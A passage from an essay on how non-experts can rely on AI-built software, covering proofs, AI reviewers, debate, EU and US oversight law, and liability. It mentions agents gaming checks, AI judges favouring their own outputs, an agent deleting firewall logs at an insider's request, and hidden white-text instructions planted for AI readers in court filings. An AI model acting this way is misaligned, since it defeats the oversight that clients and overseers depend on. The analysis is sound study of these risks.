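Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It is too strict for the clinic because it stops *p* from learning anything about other patients. The booking calendar has to show that Tuesday at ten is taken, which depends on someone else's appointment. So someone must decide that patients may learn that a slot is taken but not who took it or why. The owner is well placed to make that decision, but would probably need help to see that the formula requires it.

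### What mathematicians still have to read

In mathematics, AI systems now produce very difficult proofs that a computer has checked. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

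Mathematicians can know that the argument holds without going through it, though they may want to study it for its ideas. They still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Roughly, the conjecture compares the size of a wave over a stretch of space and time with the size of its starting shape. Size depends on an exponent *p*, and larger values give more weight to the sharpest peaks. Readers have to check that the Lean file defines size in the usual way, allows the right range of *p* and covers every dimension.

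A mistake in the formal statement could make the result trivial. For *p* = 2, the estimate follows from a textbook fact about the conservation of energy. If the formal statement had covered only that case, Lean would still have accepted a proof of it. A reader should also check the list of axioms, which Lean can print, to make sure the proof does not assume something it should establish.

This is far less reading than the whole proof, and specialists have agreed for decades on what the conjecture says. The clinic has no agreed definition of "record" or "reply", so someone has to write the first ones, and there is no community of specialists who would notice a wrong one.

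### Verified code and the layperson's wishes

Agents have also become good at writing software together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications for *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) and asked language models to write code and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On a simpler Dafny task, where models only had to verify code, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Current models would probably do far better than 27% in Lean, given what models have since proved in it.

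Coding agents can now produce larger verified programs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) examines Axon and ACDC, two compilers that coding agents wrote entirely. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run, and a mistake in it can break every program it translates. The researchers still tested these verified compilers, using random inputs and audits by other agents. They looked for defects and for cases where a checker rejected the evidence that a compiler supplied with its output. Further tests soon stopped finding new problems, and an agent repaired every problem found. Neither the original code nor the repairs showed signs that the agents had cheated to satisfy the checks.

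This is encouraging evidence that agents don't always game a check. But a compiler is a favorable case, because experts can say exactly what it must do, which is to produce a program that behaves like the original. The clinic starts with a page of plain English, which is a less exact specification.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small programming tasks in Lean, measured how well an AI can turn such a page into a formal specification. Given one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of them, a correct specification for 51.0%, and a complete proof for only 3.6%. Newer models would surely do better on all three. But errors in the specification are more dangerous than errors in the proof, because the checker catches only errors in the proof. A stronger prover could even make matters worse for a careless client, who would more often receive a valid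 proof of the wrong property.

Wang and colleagues propose directly measuring how closely the specification an agent infers matches the one the user has in mind. They note that researchers can't yet do this reliably, partly because few conversations between users and coding agents are public. They also describe a common pattern in which the agent starts building before asking about unstated constraints, the user rejects the result and explains further, and new misunderstandings appear.

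Concrete examples may help more than formulas. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues used a model to propose test cases, had users mark whether each expected result was right, and discarded code that didn't match their answers. In a study with 15 programmers, those who worked this way were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and found the task less demanding. The clinic's owner could answer a similar question: "Patient 218 exports a list of appointments. Should patient 217's name be on it?" It is unknown whether laypeople would gain as much as the programmers, and the method covers only the situations in the AI's proposed test cases.

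### Can a second AI review the first?

An AI reviewer can read code or a report and write an opinion without anyone first preparing tests or a formal rule. On a panel reported in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026), Elena Kvochko, who runs an AI trust company, compared this to a newsroom where one agent writes and another edits. She said the two should be separate systems because "you don't want AI to grade its own work".

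Some evidence supports her warning. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models score summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than summaries by other models or people, although human judges considered the summaries equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew.

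Buying the reviewer from another company only partly solves this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes are often alike. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

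Shared errors reduce what a second reviewer adds. Suppose a system has 100 faults and each of two AI reviewers misses 30. If their misses were independent, the second would catch 21 of the 30 the first missed, leaving 9. If the second misses 20 of the same 30, then 20 remain, and the client has two favorable reports that seem to confirm each other. The 60% figure comes from multiple-choice questions rather than code reviews, so it isn't a rate for missed security faults, but it does make it unsafe to assume that two AI reviewers' errors are independent.

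AI reviewers can still find many problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. However, some of the problems it reported did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Deng and colleagues likewise had to check their AI auditors' reports by hand before counting any vulnerability as confirmed.

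A reported fault is therefore much more useful to a client than a clean report. If the AI reviewer claims that an altered request opens patient 217's notes, a programmer can check by sending that request to a test copy, without having to trust the reviewer. If the reviewer reports no faults, the programmer has no comparable test to run.

### Debates before a non-expert judge

Debate is one way researchers have tried to help a judge who knows less than the AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each can attack the other's claims. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, so that the judge can pick the right side without being able to work out the answer alone.

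The best-known experiment is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues. AI debaters read a story and argued about a question on it. The judges had not read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When weaker AI models were the judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them generate several arguments and use the most convincing one.

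The genuine quotations probably explain much of debate's success, because neither debater could alter them and the answer to a question about a story usually depends on a few passages. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. It also worked better than letting the judge answer without help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on mathematics, coding and similar tasks without such a text.

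Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) later tested debate on claims that people actually argue about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked people to judge statements about COVID-19. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than advice from a single AI did. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views but about 5 for sceptics, whose prior beliefs made accurate judgement harder.

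For example, the clinic's owner might use debate to compare two designs for the notes, or to learn the case against opening next week. It is harder to use debate to settle whether every route to the notes is closed. If neither debater has noticed the route through the export page, the owner won't hear about it, even if both are honest.

### Research proposals and the limits of AI judgment

Often no test can settle a dispute about the quality of a market analysis, strategy or research plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge one such kind of work, proposals for AI safety research. It tests whether a model, given two proposals, picks the one that experienced researchers preferred.

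The researchers first had to find cases on which people agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for each question, and four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% for judgments made after discussion in which the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

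The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report that this was narrowly above chance and that every other model tested was within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well as guessing, although they were among the strongest models at long tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 percentage points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models.

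Part of the gap may arise because models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this in pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A researcher might well prefer a proposal that strays a little from the question but has a better idea. On 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

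A rerun in November gave no sign of that yet. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two other newer models scored near chance. This suggests that the large gains in programming and mathematics have not carried over to the task, though the margins are too wide to show that models are getting worse at it.

The comparison with people has weaknesses too. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked about web search and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% estimate is also approximate because it combines scores that different people gave the two proposals. The figure is 83% for pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals, but that covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the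 proposals to see which would have produced better research.

### What is left for people to do

| Substitute | What people no longer have to do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Repeat the same checks by hand after every change | Choose the cases and the expected results, and make sure that the tests exercise the real system |
| Mutation testing and static analysis | Read all the code to find weak tests and known kinds of mistake | Look for missing code and for rules that nobody wrote |
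| Formal proof | Follow the argument or try further cases of the proved rule | Read the statement and its definitions, decide on exceptions, and confirm that the proof covers the live system |
| AI reviewer | Search the whole work for likely faults | Confirm the reported faults, and look for those that the writer and the reviewer both missed |
| AI debate | Find the main arguments on each side | Weigh them, and ask about what neither side raised |

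The clinic's owner can do the part of this work that concerns who may see what. They would still need a programmer to check whether the formal rule covers the live database and whether a test uses a mock, but this would take fewer hours than reading all the code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) drops his earlier advice that developers review every line of AI-generated code. He still wants every change to get some review, which another agent may do, and a person to take responsibility for the decision to release it.

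## What review do laws and professional rules require, and from whom?

Osmani wants a person to take responsibility for every release, but for most software no law requires that person to know anything about code. The rules are stricter for some other work that clients cannot judge, such as court filings and structural drawings. Four questions help compare these rules: who must review the work, what competence that person needs, what they must be able to see, and what they sign.

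| Kind of work | Who must review it | Competence required | What the reviewer must be able to see | What they sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems in the EU, from December 2027 | People the deployer chooses | "Necessary" competence and training, but no licence | The system's limits, its output and signs of malfunction | Nothing |
| US software that advises health professionals and is exempt from device rules | Nobody must, but the professional using it must be able to | Enough to understand the basis of the advice | The basis of each recommendation | Nothing under this rule |
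| US court filings | The lawyer who files them | A law licence and competence in the matter | The facts and the authorities cited | The filing |
| US engineering designs under the licensing laws | The engineer in charge | A licence and competence in the field | The design work while it is under way | The final drawings, with a seal |
| Accounts of US listed companies | An independent accounting firm | Registration with the audit regulator | The company's records and outside evidence | An opinion on the accounts |
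| Most commissioned software | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nothing |

American states write their own rules for lawyers and engineers, so those rows give only the common pattern.

### Oversight of high-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act splits human oversight between a provider and a deployer. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that providers supply the basic tools for oversight and deployers assign capable people to do it. Under the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that sells its own coding agent is also a provider in this sense.

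The provider's part is in Article 14. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

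1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

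Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These requirements come close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. But Article 26 does not require a licence, a minimum time per decision or any measurement of how many errors the overseers catch, so each deployer has to work out what is "necessary".

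These duties apply only to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. Writing a booking system is not a high-risk use. The Act also regulates AI systems rather than everything they produce, and the clinic's booking system may contain no AI. The clinic is a deployer of the coding agent, but these two articles do not require it to have anyone check what the agent wrote.

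The position changes if the owner asks the agent for a tool that uses a language model to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. The clinic would probably become the tool's provider as well as its deployer by putting it into service under its own name. The owner would then be responsible for designing oversight into a system whose code they cannot read. Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts someone who makes a similar tool for purely personal use from deployer duties.

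### When the EU duties begin

Deployers do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
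| High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Many other systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the amendment clarifies this grace period. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. AI products change often, so some may lose the exemption quickly, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

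The July amendments also weakened Article 4, which does apply to the clinic. It used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff had enough AI literacy. Providers and deployers now have to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The clinic could probably comply by giving staff a short course, but that would not teach them to read access rules.

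Some other parts of the Act are already enforceable. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and deepfakes to carry labels, since 2 August 2026. Authorities can also enforce the bans on certain harmful practices, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. A client may therefore learn that an AI made something, but these rules don't require anyone to check its quality.

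### Can an oversight rule make matters worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. These policies depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, and he found that the evidence suggests they cannot. The policies therefore provide little protection, but they make it easier for an agency to defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person may also be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

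Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Part of this criticism applies to Article 14, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. The trial with physicians in Pakistan showed that training in AI does not remove this bias.

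Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight is only one of its safeguards. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, and under Article 14, oversight is especially important for risks that persist despite those requirements. An overseer who misses many errors may still catch some that would otherwise get through. For some tasks, the evidence on people working with AI is also more encouraging than Green's survey suggests, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed.

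Another defence of oversight is that it gives injured people a named person to hold to account, even if that person catches few errors. I don't find this convincing on its own, because it comes close to the blame-shifting that Green objects to. Holding overseers to account is fair only if they had the time, access and skill to find the fault.

Some people who want to keep human review support Green's demand for evidence. Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and risk management, writes that he would reject a risk assessment that listed "human review" as a safeguard without further detail. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, he argues that organisations should show that reviewers can catch realistic failures under their real working conditions.

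Green studied government algorithms, which often produce a stream of decisions about individuals. A programmer who reviews one finished booking system has more time and can test the same access rule repeatedly, so Green's evidence doesn't show that this kind of review would fail. But a law that merely required "human review" of every agent-built application could well have the effect he describes. The clinic could show its patients an approval even if the reviewer had only skimmed the agent's readiness report.

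### US rules for clinical decision software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a full transcript. To qualify, software must meet all four statutory criteria:

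1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is also to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

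The guidance gives the example of software that uses a patient's diagnosis, test results and practice guidelines to list treatment options for kidney failure. A doctor can read the guidelines and check whether they fit the patient. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

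To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and validated its algorithm. The explanation should be in plain language, even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. Doctors should be able to judge whether the patients in the underlying data resemble their own. The software should also tell them when patient information is missing or unexpected, but it should not overwhelm them with detail.

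The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January. Its 2022 guidance had attracted criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Strictly, software that gives a specific instruction about treatment fails the third criterion. But under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may propose one antibiotic for a doctor to consider. A doctor who sees a single option has nothing to compare it with, so it matters more that the doctor can check the basis for it.

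This is the clearest legal statement of what a reviewer needs to see. But the exemption depends on the software's purpose and the information it supplies, not on whether anyone reviews that information. The FDA says only that developers may need usability tests in some cases. Doctors who could check a recommendation may still follow it uncritically, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

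Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers cannot meet the third criterion, so it remains a device. This is reasonable, because most patients could not judge the basis of a medical recommendation even if they could read it. The FDA still may not have examined the software, since the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products.

These rules don't cover the clinic's booking system, because the same law separately excludes software for appointment scheduling and other administrative work. If the owner added a feature that suggested diagnoses to the clinicians, the four criteria would apply. If the feature sent its suggestions to patients, it would be a device. The agent could add either feature in an afternoon, and the owner might not realise that the software's legal status had changed.

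### What lawyers must verify

American lawyers may use AI but remain responsible for the result. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, its ethics guidance on generative AI, which calls for "an appropriate degree of independent verification" (quoted in Clio's *How to Verify Legal AI Outputs (Legal Quality Control Checklist)*). The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. For example, checking the name of a court takes less work than checking whether a research memo has missed an exception to a rule.

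The opinion applies existing duties rather than creating new ones. Under the ABA's Model Rules, which states adapt into their own binding rules, a lawyer must be competent (Rule 1.1) and supervise other lawyers and staff (Rules 5.1 and 5.3). Clio, which sells AI tools to law firms, treats supervising AI as an extension of the duty to supervise people. It recommends that a lawyer review at least everything the firm files, sends to a client or relies on for legal advice.

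A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports their arguments. In the best-known AI case under this rule, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. Several did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they stood by the invented cases when the court questioned them. The colleague who signed was responsible even though someone else had done the research.

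A lawyer can also find the errors and still file them. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had noticed invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The uncorrected draft went to the court anyway. Hopkins concludes that approval should apply to a specific version of a document, so that nobody can swap in a different version unnoticed.

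Clients in litigation have a further protection, because the opposing lawyer also reads the filing and gains by finding faults in it, and a judge may look up the cases. The clinic lacks this protection, since nobody except perhaps an attacker routinely looks for faults in its access rules.

These duties protect people who hire a lawyer. If someone asks an AI agent to write a contract and signs it without legal advice, no lawyer has to check it.

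### Engineers and auditors

Engineering rules require supervision while the work is being done. US states generally let licensed engineers seal only documents that they prepared or had under their "responsible charge", which a model law that many states draw on defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The engineer must also be competent in the relevant field, so an engineer competent only in drainage should not seal a bridge design.

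Under this standard, an engineer usually cannot stamp a finished design from a stranger or an AI after only reading it through. The engineer needs to have set the requirements, made or approved the important choices, and checked the calculations closely enough to adopt them as their own.

In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who had used AI to draft a report and produce design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the plans only briefly, and the client found errors in them, including missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans, though it did not object to AI drafting tools as such. The board's opinions are ethical guidance and do not bind courts.

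If the clinic's owner hired a programmer only after the agent had finished, the programmer would not have had responsible charge in the engineering sense, because they would have had no say in how the agent stored the notes or divided the system into parts. To meet the engineers' standard, the owner would have had to hire the programmer three days earlier.

Auditors, by contrast, examine work that others have finished. They are not supposed to have helped prepare the accounts, because they would then be checking their own work. For companies listed in the United States, an experienced reviewer from outside the audit team must also approve the audit before the audit firm issues its opinion. Auditors sample transactions and confirm some facts with outsiders, such as banks. Their opinion offers reasonable assurance, but not a guarantee, that the accounts are free of important misstatements.

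Both models could work for software. A reviewer who supervises the work as an engineer does can prevent bad design choices, but may be slow to question choices they helped to make. A reviewer who keeps an auditor's distance can question the work more easily, but some mistakes are expensive to correct by the time they arrive.

### What a signature does for the client

A client who cannot judge a structural drawing can still look for the engineer's seal and ask the licensing board whether the licence is valid. The seal indicates that someone with tested knowledge has accepted responsibility for the design and could lose their licence for carelessness. It also identifies the person to ask about a doubtful detail and to approach if the structure fails, although it does not show how likely the client is to be compensated.

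The client still doesn't know how well the engineer did the review. The system depends on licensing boards, courts and other professionals catching enough careless reviewers to make the rest take care.

Signatures can also be false. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, another case that Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. A client needs no expertise to find a signer's contact details independently and ask whether they signed the document.

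A signature on software needs more care than one on paper because software can change after it is approved, while an engineer's sealed drawing stays the same. After a programmer approves an access rule, the clinic's owner can ask the agent for a new report page and unknowingly undo the rule. The programmer's approval would then cover a version that nobody uses any more, much like the corrected draft in the Florida case.

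Reviewers also have to see everything that affects the result. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid instructions to AI systems in his court filings, using tiny white text on a white background. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide on the filings. But if a court had used AI to summarise them, a clerk who checked the visible pages would have missed the instructions that influenced the summary. A programmer who signs off the clinic's screens without seeing the database rules has a similar problem.

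### The gap for commissioned software

Most commissioned software has no equivalent of the engineer's seal. Anyone may write or review a booking system for a clinic. From 2013 to 2019, a national council in the United States offered a professional engineering exam in software, but discontinued it after it attracted only 81 candidates. Regulators require evidence of testing for software in aircraft and many medical devices, but these rules don't cover ordinary business applications.

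Data protection law fills part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with suitable safeguards and, where appropriate, to test them regularly. In the United States, the HIPAA security rule requires most medical practices to assess the risks to electronic patient records and to evaluate their protections periodically. Both laws apply to the clinic's visit notes whether a person or an agent wrote the system. But the clinic can choose who does the assessment, and neither law requires a licensed programmer.

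The owner can therefore be legally responsible for the security of the notes without anyone competent ever having checked it.

Not requiring review of software is easier to defend for a private to-do list than for an application that holds medical records. Requiring a licence for all software would make many harmless applications too expensive to build. The existing rules mostly depend on the kind of work or profession, so they miss ordinary-looking applications that hold sensitive data.

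### Official guidance on using agents

Government security agencies have published advice on AI agents that goes further than the law but is not legally binding. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is addressed to governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued its own notice the next day.

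Its central recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should start with small, clearly defined tasks and prefer reversible actions, even if these are less efficient.

The agencies want a person to approve each high-impact action beforehand. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. In one of the guidance's examples, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which deletes evidence that investigators might need. The guidance recommends holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

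It is less specific about who that person should be. It recommends clearly assigning responsibility for errors and improving AI literacy across the organisation, but it does not specify reviewers' qualifications or a form of sign-off. It also acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that when several agents share a task, it may be hard to tell which one caused an error. One remedy it suggests is having agents check each other's output, but this is weaker than it sounds because AI models often make the same mistakes. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also want human approval.

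Most of the guidance concerns agents that act inside an organisation's systems, such as one that approves payments, and much less of it covers the finished products that agents build. The clinic's agent might never touch a real patient record while it builds the booking system, so the owner could reasonably call the building work low-risk, but the risk begins when patients start using the system.

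An appendix on what organisations should do before introducing agents sets a stricter condition, which is that they should build into their systems only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Few companies could meet this condition for all the software they run, and the clinic's owner could not meet it for the database rules.

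## Who bears the loss when unchecked work fails?

An owner who puts a system online without understanding its risks may have to pay for the resulting losses. Suppose a stranger alters a request to the clinic's booking system, downloads every visit note and posts some of them online. The clinic is in an EU country, has 400 patients, and has paid €50 a month for the agent for a year. Investigators, lawyers and letters to patients cost it €20,000, and the patients want compensation.

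| Claim | Likely legal basis in the EU | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patients against the clinic | Data protection law | Each patient has to show some harm |
| Clinic against the provider | Their contract | The clinic agreed to do the checking, and the contract limits what the provider pays |
| Patients against the provider | Data protection law, if the provider hosts the records | The provider must have broken a duty of its own |
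| Patients or clinic against the model developer | Negligence or product liability | There is usually no contract, and the law covers few of the losses |

### What the client agrees to check

The contract largely decides what the clinic can recover from the provider. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 15 August, make the user "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable supplies its service "as is" and does not guarantee that the service is secure or the output accurate. Users pay for each agent action with prepaid credits, and Lovable does not return credits when the output is wrong unless the law requires it.

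The terms limit Lovable's total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim, except where the law forbids this. For the clinic, that would be €600. If the patients' claims come to €40,000, the breach costs the clinic €60,000 in all, and a fully successful lawsuit would recover 1% of that. The terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and require customers to sue individually in Delaware.

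The clinic might even owe Lovable money. Users on standard plans are not allowed to upload HIPAA-protected health information or other sensitive data without a separate agreement. An owner who does so anyway must indemnify Lovable by covering its losses from any resulting claims. Lovable's *Legal Terms & Policies* lists a different set of documents for enterprise customers, including a data processing agreement that an owner who signed up with a credit card may never have seen.

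Other companies leave evaluation to the customer too. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover a coding agent for businesses, include the sentence "It is your responsibility to evaluate whether Output is appropriate". Customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. Anthropic's terms for its models, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, describe the customer's responsibility in nearly the same words.

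Anthropic's customer is often another provider, which builds an agent on the model and sells that agent. The model developer therefore leaves evaluation to the provider, and the provider leaves it to the clinic. The clinic cannot leave it to its patients, who have not agreed to anything and cannot see the code.

If the clinic hires an expert, it can claim against that expert, but probably not against the provider. Lovable certifies outside experts who build applications for clients. Under Lovable's *Expert Program Terms*, certification is not a warranty of an expert's work, and Lovable has no obligations under the expert's contract with a client. If a certified expert missed the access rule, the clinic could recover only what the expert or the expert's insurer could pay.

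### What a negotiated contract adds

Larger companies can bargain for better terms. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, covers hiring integrators, which are firms that design, build and support AI agents inside a client's business. Some integrators work at the client's direction and charge for their time, so the client pays for any overrun. Others promise a defined result for a fixed price, or share savings and overruns with the client.

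A fixed-price promise appeals to a client who cannot supervise the work, but it depends on a precise description of the result, and the integrator charges extra for the risk. The clinic's subscription is closer to paying for time, because the agent uses up credits whether or not the system is any good. The clinic also has no integrator to ask for an explanation of the result.

Mayer Brown also recommends agreeing on how to test performance. An agent can handle a case correctly once and fail the next time, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence. The contract might set an accuracy threshold over an agreed set of cases, followed by measurements in ordinary use. The client should have a right to the agent's logs, instructions and model versions, both during the contract and for some time after it ends. After a breach, those records could help establish whether the agent ever wrote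 the missing rule.

| | Lovable's standard terms | Negotiated integration contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the work | The user | Both parties, through agreed acceptance tests |
| Promise of a result | None | Possible for a defined scope |
| Limit on liability | Twelve months' payments | Often tied to fees, with higher "super caps" for some losses |
| Claims by outsiders | The user indemnifies Lovable in several situations | The parties negotiate who indemnifies whom |

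Contracts that outsource a whole business function go further, because the client gives up some control and the supplier commits to results in return. Warranties (promises about the quality of the work) and indemnities usually back this commitment. If the clinic paid a firm to run its bookings, it could seek a warranty that the firm's system kept patients' records separate, and an indemnity against losses if it did not.

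For integration deals, Mayer Brown suggests that responsibility should follow control. An integrator that chooses the tools and configures the agents should take responsibility for the result, while a client that insists on a tool against advice should bear more of the risk. The firm concedes that this is hard to apply, because a failure may come from the client's data, a change to the model or an outage that neither party controls.

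Even a good contract may leave much of the loss with the client. An integrator's fee can be small compared with the harm a faulty system does, so a liability limit based on fees may cover only a fraction of it. AI providers' indemnities are typically narrow and have many conditions. A refund does little to help either. Deloitte repaid the last instalment for its faulty report in Australia. Even if the clinic got its whole subscription back, it would still have lost €59,400.

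### Patients against the clinic

None of these contracts binds the patients. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the "controller" of the records, the organisation that decides why and how to use them. Anyone harmed by an infringement can claim compensation from the controller, including for distress. The UK has similar rules. Its data regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

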